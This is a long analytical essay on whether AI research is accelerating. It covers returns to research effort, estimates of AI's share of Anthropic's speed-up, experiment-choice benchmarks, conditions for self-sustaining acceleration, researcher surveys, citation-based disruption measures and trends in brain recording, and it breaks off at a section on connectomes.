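For AI, researchers often summarise the relationship between effort and results in a single number, r:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If r is 2, each doubling of research inputs comes with two doublings of software efficiency. By the same calculation, Moore's law had an r of about 5, because transistor density grew 35% a year while research effort grew about 7%. Ideas can therefore get harder to find while the returns to effort remain very good.

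The number comes from a standard formula for the production of ideas, which *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies to AI. With A for software efficiency and E for research inputs, and leaving out a constant,

yearly improvement in A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how quickly percentage gains get harder as software improves, and λ measures how much extra input helps at any one time. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of E^λ ÷ A^β. For that rate to stay constant, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so A grows r times as fast as E, where r = λ ÷ β.

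Whether r is above or below 1 matters if AI systems do the research themselves. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. E then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. If λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months when r is 2, and 24 and 48 months when r is 0.5.

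Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects estimates of the ratio's numerator. The table combines these estimates and Erdil and Besiroglu's image recognition estimate with two assumed growth rates for research inputs.

| Kind of software | Efficiency doubles every | r if inputs double every 12 months | r if inputs double every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
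| Image recognition, Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu | 9 months (4 to 25) | 1.3 (0.5 to 3) | 2.7 (1 to 6) |
| Language models | 8 months (5 to 14) | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.4) | 3 (1.7 to 4.8) |
| Other algorithms, fastest quarter | under 12 months | above 1 | above 2 |
| Other algorithms, next quarter | 12 to 36 months | 0.3 to 1 | 0.7 to 2 |
| Other algorithms, slowest half | almost no progress | near 0 | near 0 |

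Forethought settled on a doubling time of about six months for language models, partly to allow for improvements after pre-training. It concluded that software efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, which puts r above 1. But Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten, enough to move r from well above 1 to well below it.

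### Labour and compute for experiments

Forethought used the number of human researchers as its measure of effort. But AI researchers also need compute, because they test most ideas by training networks. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula with both inputs, taken from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

software progress = k × labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

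Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55), doubling compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast.

Including compute can greatly reduce r. If the number of researchers doubles every two years and experiment compute doubles every six months, combined inputs double about 1.2 times a year under Greenblatt's weights (0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 2). If language-model software doubles in efficiency 1.5 times a year, r is about 1.3, compared with 3 when only researchers are counted.

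It also raises the value that r must exceed for progress to accelerate. If the number of chips is fixed, AI researchers can multiply but their experiment compute can't, so that value is 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* instead treats experiment compute as the only input, in which case extra researchers wouldn't speed up progress at all.

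### How much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI

METR found that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast. According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so outsiders can only work out what the 80% figure would imply.

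Cotra calculated how much AI would have to be helping Anthropic's researchers. She starts from software progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast as before and gives labour and experiment compute equal weight:

software progress = k × labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the whole speed-up has to come from labour, which must rise by the square of the speed-up. That means 4 times for a twofold speed-up and 9 times for a threefold one. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about 10. Before that adjustment, Greenblatt's weights would give a range of 3.5 to 7.4 instead of 4 to 9.

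A tenfold speed-up here means that researchers get ten days of work done in one, including thinking, reading and meetings. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less. Anthropic employees informally put their own gain at about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her figure. But these are people's impressions of their own productivity. Earlier in the year, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considered even a fourfold gain of this kind very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, he had also expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

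Tadepalli disputes the assumption about compute. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they produce K times as much to test, and each chip used for experiments becomes more valuable. Anthropic then has a strong incentive to increase its experiment compute K-fold as well. With Greenblatt's weights, software progress speeds up by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

A threefold speed-up in software would then need researchers to be only 3 times as productive, whereas Cotra's calculation requires 9. On a logarithmic scale, labour gets 55% of the credit and compute gets 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI (0.55 × 80) and 36% for compute, and leaves 20% for everything else. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments.

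The weakest part of this argument is that Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, says that Tadepalli also assumes each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last, and that he admits this is probably false. Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them away from training and customers. If the cost of an extra unit rises 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute, then when researchers become K times as productive, the company should multiply its experiment compute by only about K^0.29. A tenfold gain in productivity would then justify only a doubling of compute, and AI's share of the credit would rise to about 80%.

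The weights are uncertain too. If companies spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, the weights should match each input's share of spending. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.9 billion on staff. That would give labour a weight of about 0.41 and reduce AI's share of the acceleration to 33%. But the compute figure also includes final training runs, and the staff figure includes people who do no research, so this is only a rough check.

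Part of the disagreement is about what it means to attribute a speed-up to AI. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had given its researchers more to test, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute. AI would then have caused the speed-up from both, and METR's 80% could be right. Barlark reports that Tadepalli considers this the most charitable reading of METR. But measuring progress in ideas apart from computing power requires counting the two contributions separately, and on Tadepalli's assumptions nearly half of the AI-driven speed-up came through more compute.

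Another possible explanation for the acceleration involves little help from AI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, compares the two companies' records on the Epoch index in a comment on METR's report. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning training. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody credits coding agents with the first change, because they weren't good enough then. The second could be the same benefit from reasoning training, arriving a year later. This explanation fits the public data about as well as METR's, but future data should soon distinguish them. Reasoning training would increase the rate of improvement once, whereas AI assistance that keeps improving should increase it further.

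Company records could settle much of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting on how the company allocates compute and how much of its research AI performs. If Anthropic published several years of figures for experiment compute, readers could see whether that compute had grown in step with researchers' productivity.

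### Comparing AI and experts at choosing experiments

Research also depends on skill in choosing experiments, which neither headcount nor compute measures. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill by separating the choice of experiments from the programming. A person or an AI model acted as the researcher and described each experiment in words. The same AI coding agent carried out the experiments for every researcher, using a single Nvidia H100 chip, and reported the results. The eight tasks were small versions of real AI research problems, such as choosing training text, and each attempt was limited to 40 hours of chip time.

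Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Their main measure is

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed for a score ÷ chip time the model needed

The best of 20 models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost 282 dollars, compared with 9,123 dollars for an expert. In the two-input formula, making experiment compute go 2.3 times as far would multiply the rate of software progress by 2.3^0.45, or about 1.45.

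The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. This may not reflect an acceleration in research judgement, because the quality of the models' final results, measured against the experts', has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant change of pace.

A likely reason for the difference is that results improve more slowly as an attempt goes on. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 10 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that takes all 40 hours to reach 0.9 has a multiplier of 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. If a later model reaches 1.0 in 20 hours and improves only slightly after that, its multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. The multiplier has risen eightfold, although the final score has risen by little more than a tenth. Both measures are accurate, but acceleration in the multiplier doesn't mean that the models' discoveries are improving at an increasing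 rate.

To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model search the literature and sort 540 of the models' submissions into four groups: standard methods with adjusted settings, combinations of published methods, published methods with a structural change, and methods with a new component. None of the submissions had a new component, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. The human experts did no better, since 92% of their submissions were adjustments or combinations and the other 8% made a structural change to a published method. The test therefore shows that skilled recombination is enough to do well on problems of this size, not that AI lacks an inventiveness that people have.

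Real research is also less well defined than these tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The problems were also chosen in advance. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests the choice of problem by giving AI agents earlier papers and comparing their proposals with the research that people published next. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents reached 18% of the human level at matching ideas and about 26% at matching citations. They found general directions more easily than specific approaches. The test is biased because it counts a good idea as a failure if nobody else pursued it.

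### When acceleration could sustain itself

AI can speed up research without setting off a process that keeps accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They add up two effects of a 1% improvement in software. The first is its direct effect on further improvements, which is usually less than 1% because ideas get harder to find. The second is indirect, since better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the two effects add up to more than 1%. For example, if the direct effect is 0.6%, the indirect effect must be more than 0.4%.

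Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point of capability on the Epoch index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. They put the actual figure since coding agents appeared at about 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The index has risen by 15.5 points a year since April 2024, and at that pace 9% per point compounds to almost a fourfold gain in productivity each year, which is large but still not enough. They add that the figure per point seems to be increasing, and they don't rule out its crossing the threshold in the near future.

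TasteVal might supply some of what is missing. Since December 2025 the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, or about 15% a point. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if AI ran all the experiments and companies spent nothing on human researchers, this rate would make acceleration self-sustaining across most of Cunningham and colleagues' range of estimates. If a third of research spending still went to people, acceleration would be self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

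Both calculations use benchmark scores to estimate how useful AI is in research, and Ramez Naam's sceptical case is strongest on this point. He found much shorter time horizons on OpenAI's and Google's internal research tasks than benchmark trends implied, and slower growth at OpenAI. If each benchmark point adds less to real research than it seems to, the feedback is weaker than these calculations suggest. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a similar possibility when they distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI could become excellent at optimising programs with clear scores, with progress there even accelerating, while people, data or chips still limited the rest of AI research.

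### Experiments with and without explanations

Researchers can use compute for experiments to understand a method or to get by without understanding it. According to Barlark, one employee quoted in METR's report said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. If one of the ten improves a model, the company has made software progress but may not understand any better why the idea worked. The speedrun agents that used 10,000 training runs to save 60 steps worked in much the same way.

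In TasteVal, human experts usually changed one thing at a time. The strongest also began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 often bundled several training runs into one experiment and rarely repeated a run to check whether the result was due to chance. The human approach makes it easier to tell which change helped, and therefore to form an explanation that applies to the next problem.

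Understanding can also save compute, because researchers don't need to run an experiment if they can predict its result. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict the scores. Guessing that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21 because of random variation. The best models had closed about half of the gap between these two errors. Errors had fallen by only about 0.05 a year, and extending that trend would close 90% of the gap around October 2030. This rate isn't directly comparable to that of the compute multiplier, which uses a different scale, but nothing in the forecasts resembles a doubling every three months.

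More thought before each experiment may help too. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, it read more widely, often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and set conditions for stopping a failing run. It used compute about 1.38 times as efficiently, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 means there may have been no improvement.

Large experiments can also produce explanations, or at least reliable rules. DeepMind needed many costly training runs to find the Chinchilla correction, but other developers could then use it to plan models they had not yet trained. A company could check whether its progress comes from better understanding or from more compute by recording predictions before its experiments. If understanding is growing, the predictions should get more accurate and each gain should need fewer runs, whereas if compute is substituting for understanding,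 the runs per gain will keep rising while the predictions stay about as accurate as before.

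## What researchers judge and what publication records show

Efficiency figures give equal weight to a deep idea and a minor engineering trick if both save the same amount of compute. Comparing the ideas themselves requires other evidence, such as experts' judgements and records of how later publications use the ideas.

### Hanson's poll

The economist Robin Hanson did AI research at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he went back to a conference on probability in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that over about twenty years the areas he knew best had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from their starting point to human-level ability, without noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. Over thirty years he saw a slowdown, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on reasoning with probabilities had been such a big advance.

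Hanson put the same question to other experts he met over the next five years. Melanie Mitchell said research on analogies had come 5% of the way, and Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing. Wendy Hall put computer-assisted training at less than 1%. Hanson asked people to judge their field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that they couldn't redefine it around whatever had gone well.

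Of the roughly 15 experts who took part, four thought progress was speeding up, three thought it was steady and two thought it was slowing down, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI). The rest gave no recorded opinion. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page last updated in 2020, dates all three "steady" answers to 2012 and the four reports of acceleration to 2014–2016. Three of those four experts said progress had picked up only in the previous two to five years, which fits the spread of neural networks after AlexNet. But these are nine people in different subfields, and the two who saw a slowdown answered in 2014 and 2015.

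The poll also gives a crude forecast. At a constant pace, a field that covers 5% of the distance in 20 years needs 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years to cover all of it. AI Impacts used this method and got a median of 372 years from 2020. Language processing has since progressed far faster than that, so either the pace rose sharply after the experts answered or they had misjudged how far they had come. *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015) suggested that such a small sample might by chance have drawn on slow subfields or people who were hard to impress.

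### Surveys of thousands of researchers

Katja Grace, who wrote the 2013 study of progress in six domains, has since run much larger surveys with colleagues, emailing researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), a journal article published in October 2025, covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In each round, Grace and her colleagues asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, and whether progress there had been faster in the first or second half of their time in it.

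| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents to the whole survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Second half faster | 67% | 56% | 60% |
| First half faster | 10% | 18% | 17% |

Grace and colleagues take this to suggest that progress has accelerated over respondents' careers. It is some evidence for that, but the median respondent in 2023 had worked in the area for only five years. That respondent was comparing roughly 2018 to 2021 with 2021 to 2023, a period that ended with the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

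The question also doesn't distinguish acceleration from steady growth. When something grows by a constant percentage, its absolute gains get larger each year, so a respondent who thinks in absolute gains will say the second half was faster.

The 2016 survey also included a question that tests for acceleration without asking respondents to judge it directly. Respondents estimated what share of the distance to human-level ability their area had covered since they joined it. AI Impacts extrapolated each answer in the same way as Hanson's. The median projected wait from 2020 was 24 years for people with less than ten years in their area, 86 years for those with at least ten, and 142 years for the eight people with at least twenty.

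Real acceleration would produce a gap like this. If a field covered half a percent of the distance to its goal each year for 15 years, then 2 percent each year for 5, a 20-year veteran would have seen 17.5% of the progress needed and would expect the rest to take 94 more years at that average pace. Someone who joined five years ago would expect only 41. But newcomers may also overrate what has happened since they arrived. AI Impacts mentions both explanations, and the survey can't distinguish between them.

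### Memory, field and self-interest

We have good reason to doubt researchers' memories of AI progress. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the surveys' forecasts with what happened. The 2022 survey repeated some questions about things AI had already done, and respondents mostly placed them in the future. A program had beaten top poker players in 2019, for example, but the median answer for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey, and Alexander's judges found that it met five more milestones that the experts had expected to take four to ten years.

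People who don't know what AI can already do may also misremember how fast it has progressed. But the survey assigned these milestones at random, so a vision researcher might have been asked about poker. The question about acceleration concerned each respondent's own area, which they presumably know better.

Surveying the same researchers repeatedly would rely less on memory. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, resurveyed people from a 2016 survey three years later and could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. Researchers could ask a larger panel every year how much the past twelve months had added to understanding of AI, then compare the answers given at the time.

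Researchers' choice of field can also bias the results. People move into areas that are doing well, so a survey of current researchers includes few who left a stagnant one. Those who stay may have a narrow view. Hanson, for example, worked on probability and judged the pace of progress partly by a landmark in that subject.

Self-interest could bias answers in either direction. A researcher who needs funding has a reason to report fast progress, while one whose methods have gone out of fashion may undervalue whatever replaced them. People in industry often have the most to gain and the best view of unpublished work, but in 2023 they were only 61% as common in a sample of respondents as in a sample of non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. The surveyors offered everyone $50, partly to attract people who had no strong views on the future of AI.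 This probably helped, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when machines would match people at everything.

Small changes in wording can also change the answers a lot. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Answers to vaguer questions, such as how fast a field has moved, are probably at least as sensitive to wording.

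### Imagining half the hardware or half the ideas

The surveys also compared how much ideas and computing had contributed to progress in AI. Respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade if one of five inputs had been halved: researchers' effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training data, funding, or progress in algorithms. According to the 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress most. Halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have reduced it least, though respondents thought all five inputs mattered substantially.

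This is weaker support than it first appears for Sutton's view that compute deserves most of the credit, because "half" meant different things for different inputs. For computing, respondents had to imagine that costs had fallen half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the price of a calculation actually fell 100-fold over the decade, they had to imagine a 10-fold fall, which leaves a given budget with a tenth of the compute. For researcher effort, they had to imagine only a halving. Losing nine tenths of one input should usually slow progress more than losing half of another, even if the two are equally important.

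For algorithms, "half as much progress" is ambiguous. One respondent may imagine half as many new methods, and another a 10-fold instead of a 100-fold fall in the compute needed for a given result. Grace and colleagues also received so many answers of 0% and 100% that they suspect some people misunderstood the question. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much ideas contributed. It would be better to ask respondents what today's researchers could do with the algorithms of ten years ago, and then what they could do with today's algorithms and the computers of ten years ago. Researchers could check some of those answers by experiment.

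### Comparing discoveries in pairs

Judging which of two discoveries matters more is easier than rating the pace of a whole field. For a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen therefore asked physicists which was more important in pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries, such as the neutron and the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. After 93 physicists had judged 1,370 pairs, Collison and Nielsen calculated how often the discoveries of each decade beat those of other decades.

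Physics did best from the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics was new, and later decades did worse. Similar surveys in chemistry and in medicine showed a slight improvement in the later twentieth century. Because spending on science had grown enormously, Collison and Nielsen concluded that each important discovery now costs far more. Their comparisons favor old discoveries, which have had longer to prove useful and to fill the textbooks from which the judges learned. They also stop at the 1980s, because prizes are awarded years after the discoveries.

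The same method would work for AI. Judges' choices can be turned into scores with a simple formula, closely related to the one behind chess ratings:

chance that idea A beats idea B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

An idea with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the answers. Forty ideas make 780 pairs, so 100 judges who each compared 15 pairs would cover every pair about twice.

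Compiling a list of AI's best discoveries would be hard, because no prize has picked them out for a century as the Nobel prizes have for physics. Somebody would have to collect candidates, perhaps from textbooks and review articles. Taking the ten best from each decade would make every decade look equally productive, a problem Scott Alexander pointed out in the evidence for Rescher's law. If the list had no length limit, the average importance of its ideas would be misleading. A decade with 5 major ideas and 15 lesser ones would have a lower average than a decade with only 5 major ones, even though it produced more. It would be better to count the ideas in each period that were more important than a fixed reference idea, such as the Chinchilla correction.

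The organisers would need to ask the judges separately which idea did more to improve AI systems and which did more to explain how learning or intelligence works. Shazeer's unexplained function might do fairly well on the first question and should do badly on the second. The organisers would also have to decide how to date an idea like mixture-of-experts, which appeared in 1991 but became important much later. The publication date shows when people had the idea, but the date it came into use depends partly on when they had enough compute.

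Finally, the exercise would have to be repeated, with judges always rating ideas about five years after publication so that recent ones aren't at a disadvantage for being new. Nobody can go back and poll the researchers of 1975, so a fair series could begin only now. Detecting a change in the rate would take at least three periods, or more than a decade.

### The disruption index

Citations offer records that go back much further. The disruption index, also called the CD index, measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on. Suppose a new paper cites one older paper, and five later papers cite one or both of them:

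| Later paper | Cites the new paper | Cites the older paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | yes |

Let F be the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the older one. The index is

D = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

which here gives (3 − 1) ÷ (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.4. The score is 1 if everyone who cites the new paper ignores its predecessor and nobody else cites the predecessor, and −1 if everyone cites both. Analysts usually count only the citations from the first five years.

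In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk calculated the index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. The finding reached congressional hearings and White House speeches, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*.

Even if the fall is real, the number of new ideas may not have dropped. If 100 disruptive papers appear every year while the total rises from 1,000 to 10,000, their share drops from 10% to 1% and average disruptiveness falls. INSEAD, the business school where Park now works, likewise says that breakthroughs still happen but make up a shrinking share of a fast-growing literature.

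### The dispute over missing references

The index is very sensitive to missing data. Suppose that, in the example above, the database is missing the new paper's reference list. Paper 4 then seems to cite only the new paper, and paper 5 drops out of the calculation. The score rises from 0.4 to 4 ÷ 4 = 1, the maximum.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that this had happened on a large scale. The 2023 study's averages included 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1, but a bug in the plotting software had left them off its chart of scores. In another large database, 97% of the papers with that score had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 such papers at random, and 93 did contain references.

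Such records are more common among older papers, which is enough to create a false decline. If 20% of early papers and 2% of recent ones lack references, and all other papers average zero, the average score falls 90%, from 0.20 to 0.02, with no change in how science works. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers with perfect scores, the decline for papers almost disappeared and the decline for patents shrank substantially. They also shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number of references in each paper, and found nearly the same fall, which can't have come from researchers' choices about whom to cite. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, similarly objected that the patent data omitted citations to patents from before 1976, which made older patents look more original.

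*Nature* published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026. In the reply, Park, Leahey and Funk say they reran the analysis with their critics' data, exclusions and statistical model and still found a decline. They say the remaining decline equals the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. They also say that a fifth of the items in the critics' sample are not research. These items include editorials, obituaries and children's books, which cite nothing, so their missing references are not database errors.

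The critics' own numbers partly support this complaint. About 22% of the papers in the database they used have a perfect score, compared with about 4% in the one used for the 2023 study. But 4% is still more than enough to distort an average close to zero. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025) reports a regression in which having no recorded references raises a paper's score by 0.69. After allowing for this, the remaining decline by 1969 was about 0.013. A small real decline probably remains after the corrections, at least in some data, but most of the dramatic decline reported in headlines disappears. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where most of the critics work, adds that the correction doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking either.

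The index would have another problem even with perfect records. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) argue that it falls automatically as the literature grows, because papers now have longer reference lists and more later papers exist to cite the works they list. If the new paper in the example had also cited a famous textbook, and five more papers cited that textbook but not the new paper, R would rise from 1 to 6 and the score would drop from 0.4 to 0.2, though the new paper would be no less original. According to The Economist, Petersen and colleagues found in a reanalysis that allowed for this effect that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015.

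The index is even less suited to the question about AI. Researchers who use transformers can cite the 2017 paper without mentioning LSTMs, so it should score as disruptive. A paper explaining why an old method works will probably score much lower, since later researchers have good reason to cite both the explanation and the method. The index therefore favors work that replaces earlier work, though many gains in understanding add to what came before without replacing it.

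### Counting concepts

Another approach is to measure the range of ideas a literature covers. In 2015 the information scientist Staša Milojević published a method that counts the distinct phrases in the titles of a fixed number of papers. The number is fixed because more papers usually contain more distinct phrases, even if the range of ideas in each batch isn't growing. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers one year with 2,000 distinct phrases in their titles, and 10,000 papers twenty years later with 9,000. The total has grown 4.5-fold, but if a random 1,000 of the later papers contain only 1,800 phrases, the same number of papers covers a slightly narrower range than before.

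Milojević applied this method to 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine. A field's range of concepts and its output of papers often grew at different times. Papers by large teams also covered a narrower range of concepts than the same number of papers by small teams.

In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos did a similar analysis of AI, using a different measure of variety. They sorted AI preprints by topic and measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics. Diversity had stopped growing in the preceding years, and papers involving companies were less diverse than academic ones. During that period, deep learning took over the field and capabilities improved quickly. Narrowing can therefore accompany rapid progress, because researchers concentrate on an idea that works, but it may also mean that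 fewer people are looking for the next one.

Repeating Milojević's count on AI papers from 2025 or 2026 would require cleaning the titles first, because the name of every new model and benchmark would count as a new concept. Old ideas that return under new labels would also inflate the count. AI writing tools could lower it if they make authors' wording more alike. Even a perfect count would measure only how many topics people write about, and a field can explain one topic much better without adding any.

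### Paper counts and unpublished work

Paper counts are a simpler but worse measure of conceptual progress. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 reports about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023. That growth partly reflects more researchers, more money and careers that depend on publishing. AI can now write papers too, so the number of papers may soon be an even poorer guide to how many people had an idea. In an extreme case, OpenAI released work on 372 open problems in one month, though many of those papers did solve something.

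Company secrecy distorts the publication record. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave test results but omitted the model's size and training method. Thousands of papers cite the report, but since it doesn't explain how to build such a model, those citations reflect the influence of a product. Secrecy can also make ideas appear newer than they are. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained it, and DeepSeek published a detailed recipe for its own in January 2025. A historian relying on publications would date the method to 2025 and wrongly credit DeepSeek with being first.

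Increasing secrecy can completely hide an acceleration. Suppose researchers have 10 important ideas in one period, 15 in the next and 30 in the third, but publish 90%, then 60%, then 30% of them. The literature would contain nine ideas from each period. If companies instead became more open, a steady flow of ideas could look like a surge.

Surveys can reveal only some of the hidden work, because the people who know about it are less likely to answer and may have signed agreements not to discuss it. Companies could instead deposit dated descriptions of their methods with an outside body, which would publish them after a few years, once they had lost most of their commercial value. Judges could then include these methods in pairwise comparisons, using the dates when researchers actually had the ideas.

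## Brain scanning and the understanding of brains

Kurzweil expected better brain scanners to lead to better explanations of how brains work. Neuroscience is a good place to test this, because researchers have tracked the growth of some of their tools for decades and have repeatedly tried to build working models from the data.

Kurzweil reported a yearly doubling for brain scanning in 2001, and his 2005 book added a chart of scanner resolution as another exponential trend. In *Planning A Head*, a letter to *Scientific American*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that the following decades would bring "far greater insight into the principles of operation of the human brain". As an example of the trend, he described a scanner under development, meant to track up to 1,000 neurons (nerve cells) at once in a living brain.

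### Recording more neurons at once

Most neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which a nearby electrode can detect. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording reviewed 56 studies from five decades and found that the largest number of neurons recorded simultaneously had doubled about every 7.4 years. They expected recordings of around 1,000 neurons within about 15 years. *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) finds that this forecast largely came true. Recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine.

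The growth may also have sped up. The neuroscience blog post *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (xcorr, 2021) reports that a curve with a rising growth rate fits the electrode data much better than steady exponential growth. Stevenson then redid the analysis and got doubling times longer than the blog's but shorter than his original one.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
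| Kurzweil, brain scanning, 2001 | about 1 year | 100% |
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 7.4 years | 10% |
| Stevenson's re-analysis, 2021 | 4.5 to 5.6 years | 13 to 17% |
| xcorr, electrodes, rate reached by 2021 | 3.6 years | 21% |
| xcorr, optical imaging | just under 2 years | over 41% |

Some of the disagreement is statistical. The blog's method gives more weight to large numbers, and therefore to recent studies, which shortens the estimated doubling time if growth has been accelerating. Kurzweil seems to have been right that the tools were improving at an increasing rate, but recording capacity has grown much more slowly than his yearly doubling.

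Optical imaging reaches more neurons but in less detail. In the usual method, neurons carry a molecule that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron is active. Microscopes can now follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex this way, but they typically take only 1 to 30 readings a second, too few to catch individual spikes in many kinds of neuron. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, account for the low sampling rate by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of useful readings per second. On that measure, recordings improved about 100-fold between 2008 and 2025, doubling about every two and a half years.

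Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half the nervous system in a roundworm. A recording of a million neurons covers only about 1% of a mouse's brain. In *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021) extrapolated recording trends and estimated that it might be two decades to a century before every neuron in a mouse can be recorded.

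### Mapping the connections

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, called synapses. To make one, researchers preserve a dead animal's brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

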